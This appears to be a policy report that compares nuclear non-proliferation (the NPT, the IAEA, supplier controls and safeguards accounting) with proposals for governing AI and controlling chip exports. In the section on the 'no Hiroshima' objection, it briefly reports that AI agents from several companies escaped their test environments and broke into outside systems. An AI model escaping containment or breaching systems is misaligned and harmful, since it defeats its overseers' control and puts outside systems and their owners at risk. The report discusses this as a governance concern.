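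Even the Lima statement is not a formal pledge. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments disavow AI that could launch nuclear weapons on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing it. It still thinks agreement may be easier on this issue than on AI or nuclear weapons in general. One reason is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as AI models do.

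### Do the nuclear conditions hold for AI?

The United States and China share some fears. In the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries for seven years, says those talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than trust. He hears both sides worry about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. He also finds it significant that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving too fast for their own government to keep up.

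The United States and China disagree about how close they are in AI. In September Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Fudan analysis cites a much narrower gap, with the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Arena is a limited measure, but a government that believes it is catching up has little reason to accept limits on its AI.

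China's reaction to proposals for a slowdown resembles the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan in 1946. This autumn Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for leading developers to "pace the frontier". He also called for tighter controls on chip exports, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, in the Brussels Times, argues that a slowdown binding China would freeze the race while America was ahead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Baruch offered more in one respect, since his plan would eventually have ended the American nuclear monopoly.

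Trump also rejected a slowdown, so Chinese suspicion is not the only obstacle. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he said at Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Rival powers' shared interest in keeping others out is much narrower for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Washington and Beijing both want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, but they are competing to supply AI to other governments. China's offer relies heavily on open-weight models, which criminals can download as easily as governments can. Strict limits on the most capable of these models would therefore reduce China's appeal abroad.

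The conditions for agreement on AI thus look more like those that led to the hotline than those that led to the NPT, because a warning channel does not require rivals to be equally strong or to share a policy towards other countries. The Indian Express's *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* likewise ranks incident reporting and crisis communication as the most feasible kind of cooperation. An accidental cyber attack by an AI could look deliberate, and a quick explanation might stop the other side from retaliating.

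### The "no Hiroshima" objection

Some critics doubt that fear can unite governments over AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that fear of nuclear war was a main motive for founding the IAEA and negotiating the NPT. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons did. Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable catastrophic risk from AI.

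Timing counts against a simple version of this objection. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. In between, the Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union and four other countries built bombs, and the superpowers developed far more destructive ones. The bombing of Hiroshima was evidently not enough to bring about agreement, because in 1946 only one side could carry out such an attack. The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended without war.

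After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could picture what they had escaped because they knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima. Leaders have no such example of an AI catastrophe, and they may read a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked.

Evidence of danger from AI has grown since 2023. In recent months, AI agents from several leading companies have escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. These incidents make a loss of control more believable, but none has caused harm on the scale Afina and Lewis had in mind, so their objection is still reasonable when applied to a treaty restricting AI development. It is weaker for smaller steps, since the United States and China have already agreed to an incident channel without a catastrophe.

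### Having a plan ready

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, four researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, consider what to do if governments do not act in time (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). They think binding cooperation on the most advanced AI is close to impossible for now, because the United States has little reason to constrain its own industry through a treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. They think a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI, could briefly weaken this resistance.

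They do not want a crisis, and they warn that the opening it created would soon close. They advise governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts now, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and build private contacts between officials and between experts. Publicly funded AI institutes would get emergency roles in advance. The drafters could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments came to approve a text.

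Their case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and they mention Chernobyl as a nuclear example. The events of 1963 also support their argument. The partial test ban had been under discussion before the Cuban missile crisis, and American disarmament proposals from April 1962 had already called for better communications between the two sides. If negotiators had started from nothing in November 1962, they might have missed their chance.

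The Baruch Plan shows that preparation alone is not enough to secure agreement. The United States had a detailed text within a year of Hiroshima, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union would have been worse off under it. A draft AI treaty that locked in an American lead would probably fail for the same reason, however severe the crisis.

An AI crisis could also drive the two countries apart. Everyone knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but after an AI-run attack on a power grid, officials might need weeks to work out whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a foreign government. If Washington and Beijing blamed each other meanwhile, the prepared treaty could go unsigned. The incident channel might then be more useful, provided the two governments had already agreed who answers it and what they must disclose.

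## How access to technology was traded for restraint

The NPT let only five members keep nuclear weapons, but most governments joined anyway. Many had no plans for a bomb, and many wanted reactors, fuel and training that only a few suppliers could provide. The suppliers offered these on condition that buyers did not use them for weapons and let inspectors check.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA Statute

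After the Second World War the United States tried to keep nuclear technology secret, even from its allies. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. On 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed sharing the technology under supervision. Governments with nuclear material would hand some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity. This would spread the benefits and leave less material for bombs.

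The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, took effect in 1957. Under Article II, the IAEA aims to spread peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Article XII allows the agency to review the design of a project it supports, demand records and send inspectors. If the country breaks these terms, the agency can suspend its help and ask for the materials back.

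These conditions covered only the agency's own projects and any others that governments chose to submit. A country could accept inspection of one reactor and build a second that was not inspected. Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material never became a major source of supply, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply their customers directly. By the end of the 1950s the United States had nuclear agreements with about 40 countries.

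Some early deals relied on little more than a promise. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it.

### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT turned these separate deals into one exchange, with duties for countries with and without nuclear weapons.

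| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and do not help other countries to make them |
| II | All other members | Do not acquire or make nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members, and every member that exports | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards |
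| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of technology |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |

Under the treaty, a country is a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These states are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

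Article III closed the gap that let a member build a second, uninspected reactor. A member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from. The rule for exports was weaker. A member could still sell a reactor to a non-member with other, uninspected plants, as long as the reactor it sold was under safeguards.

Article IV gives countries a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not guarantee them a fixed amount of help. No member has to sell a particular technology to another, and voluntary contributions pay for most of the IAEA's technical aid. Members also disagree about how far the right extends. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country can get close to building a weapon without breaking the treaty. Article X then lets that country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides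 that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and no limit on warheads. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended, but none of the five nuclear-armed members has disarmed. The other members once had some leverage, because the treaty initially ran for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for political commitments, including a promise to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The test ban was completed the next year but has still not taken effect.

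### Sellers who undercut one another

The bargain could work only if buyers had no other seller with looser conditions. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked, and customers looked elsewhere. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. American companies could not match that offer because Washington would not export such plants. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

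Meanwhile, on 18 May 1974, India had tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called the test a peaceful explosion and said it had kept its promise. India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty either.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 as meetings in London between seven nuclear exporters: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. A committee of NPT members had already drawn up a list of sensitive exports, but the new group also included France, which had not taken part in the committee and stayed outside the treaty until 1992.

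The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, published in 1978, contain a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, reactors, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. A buyer of anything on the list must accept IAEA safeguards, promise not to use the item in a nuclear explosive, protect it from theft, and get the seller's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. A buyer gains little by switching sellers if all of them set the same minimum conditions.

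American pressure also helped persuade South Korea to give up a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and France to withdraw in 1978 from a deal to sell one to Pakistan. Pakistan still built a bomb, largely with enrichment designs stolen from a European company.

The first guidelines left out the strictest condition, that a buyer accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. Canada and the United States soon required this on their own, and Canada lost business as a result. In 1979 Argentina chose a more expensive West German reactor over a Canadian one, largely because West Germany did not insist on this condition.

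The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, adopted the condition in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. It also added a second list, covering industrial goods with nuclear uses, and agreed that a member should consult any other member that had refused a sale before approving that sale itself.

### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full inspection. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted closer ties with India and saw a market for reactors. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until the last days of the negotiations.

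India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear plants and to place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme, and that the old policy had not stopped India from building weapons. Critics answered that India was getting the NPT's main benefit without joining it, and that imported fuel for power stations would let India keep more of its own uranium for bombs.

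Pakistan asked for the same exemption as India and did not get it. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group covered them. India's exemption thus weakened the rule for China, a rival supplier, as well as for India itself.

### Does the treaty reduce weapons programmes?

Four countries have built their first nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect in 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The first three were outside the treaty at the time. South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined. This record may overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that do not want nuclear weapons are more likely to join.

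Suppose 80 countries have little interest in a bomb and 20 have a strong interest. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so a country's chance of starting a weapons programme depends only on its interest.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 76 countries, of which 2% start a programme | 4 countries, of which 2% start one |
| Strong interest | 4 countries, of which 30% start a programme | 16 countries, of which 30% start one |
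| Overall | 3.4% start a programme | 24.4% start one |

In this example, non-members start weapons programmes about seven times as often as members, even though the treaty has had no effect. A fair test has to compare members and non-members that were equally interested in weapons beforehand, and between those there would be no difference.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu attempted such a test in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Since nobody can observe what a government privately wants, they estimated its attitude from the other treaties it had joined. After allowing for that attitude, they found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held up when they changed the details of the analysis.

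This is the best evidence that the NPT itself restrains governments, though it is not conclusive. A government's record on other treaties may be a poor guide to whether it would pursue a bomb in secret. American protection and Soviet pressure also held allies back, and both often accompanied NPT membership. There have been few weapons programmes, so a handful of cases can greatly change the estimates.

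### Does civilian help encourage them?

Article IV might work against Article II. Training and equipment for civilian reactors also make a weapons programme cheaper and quicker.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb. The link was stronger for countries that faced military threats.

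In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid, which ranges from cancer treatment and pest control to uranium processing. They found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the production, use and reprocessing of fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons.

Even a large relative increase can leave the risk small. If civilian nuclear help tripled a country's annual chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.2% to 0.6% (again, invented figures), its chance over 20 years would rise from about 4% to 11%. Most countries that received such help never tried to build a bomb.

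Selection also biases these studies, but in the opposite direction. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help, so a simple comparison makes the help look more dangerous than it is. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that these programmes increase a country's technical ability but also make cheating easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

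The findings are compatible if the effect of nuclear help depends on its type. Enrichment and reprocessing equipment brings a country much closer to a bomb than a radiotherapy machine does. A power station that depends on imported fuel also gives the fuel supplier some leverage. Anyone designing a similar exchange for AI would have to decide which benefits a country could keep using after breaking its promises.

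### Proposals for an AI bargain

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a three-part exchange. Members would regulate frontier models at home. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would also work together to keep advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and dangerous models away from countries that stayed out. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

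A poorer member might get cash, training, cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, or computing capacity reserved for its use. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep whatever chips or model weights it had received. Access to a model that runs on the supplier's own servers is safer to give because the supplier can cut it off, but it is worth less to a country that fears depending on a foreign government.

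In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adapted the export rule in Article III of the NPT into a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless an international agency had found that the country met agreed safety rules. Members would first register each chip and track who held it. A country that failed to meet the rules could regain access by correcting the problem.

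Belfield's case for using chips is mainly practical. The most advanced chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the electronics trade would be unaffected. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Many steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each industrial good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's second list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

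Belfield concedes that an agreement would encourage smuggling, might antagonise China, and could look as unfair as the NPT's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons. It would also be much less effective if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared several forms of control in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), including one modelled on non-proliferation. They argued that industry norms are too weak when one developer can gain a lot from harmful conduct, and that national rules weaken when governments are racing. An NPT-like arrangement would limit which countries have the most dangerous technology and set norms for how they use it.

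All of these proposals depend heavily on the United States, which has no binding federal safety rules for frontier models. It would have to either accept at home the conditions it set for foreign buyers or ask other countries to do more than it does. The NPT survived a similar inequality, but Article VI at least contained a promise to reduce it.

### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) then recommended keeping some form of tiered system, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips as leverage in deals with uncommitted countries.

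Policy towards China also loosened for a time. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, sales to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and the chips faced a 25% tariff. These conditions protected American supply and revenue and checked who the buyers were, but did not require the buyers to make their models safe.

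Neither government fully committed to the trade. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them in data centres abroad. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity will make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and could reach a third a year later.

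A new American rule, in force since 19 November, targets this rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the seller must assume it needs a licence if the data centre's operator does not disclose enough about its customers.

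The rule also requires licences for almost all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* points out that this would give Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local data centres. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls.

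### What a country outside the leading group would get

Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew from seven signatories at its launch to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). It somewhat resembles the beginnings of a bargain, since members hope for investment in minerals, factories and data centres. But its declaration does not appear to be binding as a treaty is, as Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part but has not signed.

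The partnership does not require the kind of restraint that the NPT does. The joint statement from its June summit favoured a pro-growth approach to AI, whereas O'Keefe's proposal would make safety regulation a condition of joining.

Membership does not guarantee chips either. On 15 November, Singapore, the United States and eight other members signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology that calls the signatories "aligned partners" (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The next day, the United States announced the rule that named Singapore as a smuggling risk. Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

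Israel, another signatory, has a similar problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so those without an earlier approval face immediate disruption. The United Arab Emirates did better. Most of its chip imports need licences, but American officials start from a presumption of approval.

| Arrangement | What an outside country promises | What it receives | Who sets the terms |
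|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | No nuclear weapons, and full inspection | A right to civilian technology and access to suppliers, but no fixed amount of help | Treaty members; suppliers by consensus |
| Chips for Peace (proposed) | Safety rules for frontier AI | Access to chips and a share of the benefits | Members jointly |
| Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | Certified safety rules and chip tracking | Permission to import advanced chips in quantity | Participating countries, with an international agency |
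| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains | Possible investment, but no guaranteed chips | Members by joint declaration, led by the United States |
| American chip rule | Nothing as a government; companies must check their customers | Licences, mostly case by case | The United States |

### Open-weight models

A country can also download a Chinese open-weight model without promising anything in return, which weakens any offer that consists mainly of access to models. A nuclear supplier can stop delivering fuel if a customer breaks the rules, but nobody can take back a model that a government has already copied.

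Chips are harder to replace. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors used for AI. The rest can run smaller models on ordinary servers, but they would struggle to train their own or to serve a large model to millions of people. They would still value an offer of computing power, or of early access to models better than the free ones.

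Gomes also warns that restrictions without an alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Such cases show that evasion happens, but not how many chips would have reached restricted buyers without controls.

The supply of open-weight models may depend partly on controlled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If so, stricter enforcement could slow the release of new models, though it would not affect those already in circulation.

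### Conditions set by one country

American nuclear export policy is a precedent for one country setting conditions alone. Congress made full inspection a condition of supply in 1978, which led the United States to stop providing fuel for India's Tarapur power station. France took over the supply in 1982 without requiring full inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the American condition until 1992, and until then a determined buyer could often find another supplier.

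Washington is in a stronger position with chips. China cannot yet match the best American designs, and the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But the United States relies on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to make the chips and the machines that produce them. Its controls work only while those governments cooperate, and the controls give China a strong reason to develop its own supply.

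The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it more authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to extend the bureau's authority to services that foreign companies provide.

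One country's controls can therefore deny chips to a rival for some time, but they are a poor substitute for a bargain. American policy changed direction four times between January 2025 and November 2026, while a data centre takes years to pay for itself. The rule also sets no published standard that a government such as Singapore's could meet to escape the licence requirement. Under the NPT, a country that accepts full inspection at least knows it has met the suppliers' main condition.

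O'Keefe suggests that the allies who make chip controls possible may eventually want formal procedures to restrain the most powerful member. For now, other governments can send Washington comments on the November rule until mid-January 2027, but they have no vote on what it changes.

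## How inspectors check compliance

IAEA inspectors can check whether countries keep their NPT promises because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be measured.

### From declaration to conclusion

The process starts with a declaration, in which the government gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and reports how much nuclear material enters and leaves it. The operator usually takes stock of the material in the plant once a year. The resulting list gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the material, along with any changes since the last report (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

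Inspectors then measure some of the material themselves. At a power station they can count the fuel assemblies and check serial numbers. A plant that handles powders or liquids is harder to check, because inspectors have to weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to IAEA laboratories near Vienna.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A broken seal means someone may have opened a container, and a camera over a storage pool records any movement of spent fuel. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, inspectors don't need to measure the same material again.

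Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, check the seals and recordings, and confirm that the building still matches its declared design. Some inspections come at short notice, so the operator has little time to prepare.

Analysts in Vienna compare what the government reported with what inspectors found and with outside information, such as satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec describes an IAEA database that collects news, research and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts check each entry by hand. She attributes the system's success mainly to cross-checking, since a false report would have to match several independent sources to go undetected.

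About once a year, the IAEA draws a conclusion for each country. The weaker conclusion is that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The stronger one, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material did, meaning the agency also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the two tasks involved as checking that a country's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

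### How much missing material matters

The IAEA's unit for a serious loss is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for some waste in manufacture.

Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and the IAEA (2026) counts uranium as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 60% enrichment means about 42 kg of uranium in total.

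Inspectors also have to detect missing nuclear material before a country could turn it into a weapon. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave one month as its goal for detecting missing highly enriched uranium. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a country would first have to extract, and a year for the low-enriched uranium used in most power stations.

### The material balance

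Inspectors compare the stock that should be in a plant with the stock they find:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 330 kg. The unaccounted material is 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 330 = 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium would be about as large as the one Japan designed for Rokkasho to extract plutonium from spent fuel. If its measurements have an error of 1%, the uncertainty in the balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A gap of 20 kg is therefore normal and does not mean that anyone took the plutonium.

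Inspectors must decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If they accept false alarms in 5% of years when nothing is missing, and measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 1.65 times the uncertainty, or 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, it must be another 132 kg larger, or 264 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities.

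| True loss in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

An annual balance is therefore nearly useless for noticing the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant this large.

More frequent balances let inspectors detect smaller losses. In a month the plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg with the same confidence. This is still almost three significant quantities. Monthly checks also create more false alarms, and inspectors would have to investigate each one. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, a plant that had lost nothing would have a 46% chance of at least one during the year.

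Monthly balances help less when a loss is spread over the whole year. If each month's error is independent, some errors cancel out, and inspectors could detect a total loss as small as about 76 kg. But if a scale reads slightly wrong in the same direction every month, the errors add up, and the smallest loss they could detect is again 264 kg.

Seals, cameras and fixed radiation detectors make up for much of this weakness. They can show that material left a tank or passed through a door, even when the amount is too small to appear in the accounts. At the largest reprocessing plants, inspectors also stay on site while the plant is running. The protection these measures give is harder to quantify, so the chance of detecting a small loss is less certain than the calculation above might suggest.

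Few countries have plants like this. Most nuclear sites hold fuel assemblies or other separate items, which inspectors can count without measurement error.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Material accounts can cover only the material that inspectors know about. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place.

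After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere in the country. The inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those inspectors had been visiting before the war.

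The earlier inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declared material was still there, as their procedures required. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could also request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed some reason for suspicion, and it had never used this power at an undeclared site.

The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each government decides whether to add it to its existing safeguards agreement.

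| | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the government declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of key equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors can normally go | Agreed points in declared plants | Also any place on a nuclear site, and other locations where they need to resolve a question |
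| Usual notice | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |
| Environmental samples | Declared plants | Also other locations the IAEA chooses |

Environmental sampling is especially useful for finding undeclared work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a building, and to what level, even after the equipment is gone.

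The protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. The IAEA must generally have a question to resolve before it goes outside declared sites, and governments can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial and military secrets. Iraq faced much stricter rules in 1991 because it had just lost a war. Despite the protocol's limits, the EU (2026) calls it "indispensable" for credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material.

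### The IAEA's conclusions for 2025

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2025 and drew at least some conclusion for 179 of them, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad's summary of the agency's annual statement. Two more countries, Guinea and Somalia, brought safeguards agreements into force in 2026.

| Countries | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and the Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
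| Full safeguards and the Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards without the protocol | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Old simplified agreement for countries with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None for some declared material |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected sites stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
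| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |

The broader conclusion thus covers fewer than half of these countries. When the IAEA does not draw it, the agency is not accusing the country of wrongdoing. The EU says the IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, and that the agency saw no sign of a weapons programme there.

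The 11 countries without any conclusion have the old version of the "small quantities protocol", which suspends most reporting and inspection in countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and wrote a stricter version, but each country has to agree to the change. The number of countries with the old version fell from 15 to 11 during 2025.

### Inspections, staff and money

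Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's totals for 2025, which can be compared with its figures for 2023.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Nuclear and environmental samples | 1,165 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | More than 24,000 |
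| Commercial satellite images | 1,768 | More than 2,800 |

Fieldwork fell slightly over the two years, while the IAEA bought nearly 60% more satellite images. Inspectors can use these images to spot new construction, but not to measure the plutonium inside a tank. The number of sites under safeguards also grew, from more than 1,300 in 2024 to more than 1,400 in 2025.

The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 41 days each if there were 350 of them that year. Many other people analyse samples, images and reports. *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, an article by the IAEA's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, puts the total number of people working on safeguards at more than 900, based on figures from 2018.

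*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating part of that budget. That is roughly €120,000 for each site under safeguards.

The IAEA had asked for enough money to keep up with rising prices, but its members refused. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the EU (2026) said that repeated budgets like this amount to real cuts and cannot continue without affecting the agency's work. The EU has also complained to the agency's board that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid their contributions.

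### What inspectors could count in AI

Krawec asks whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools has an equivalent for AI models or for compute. She rates each on technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start, and she explains her ratings through three examples. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

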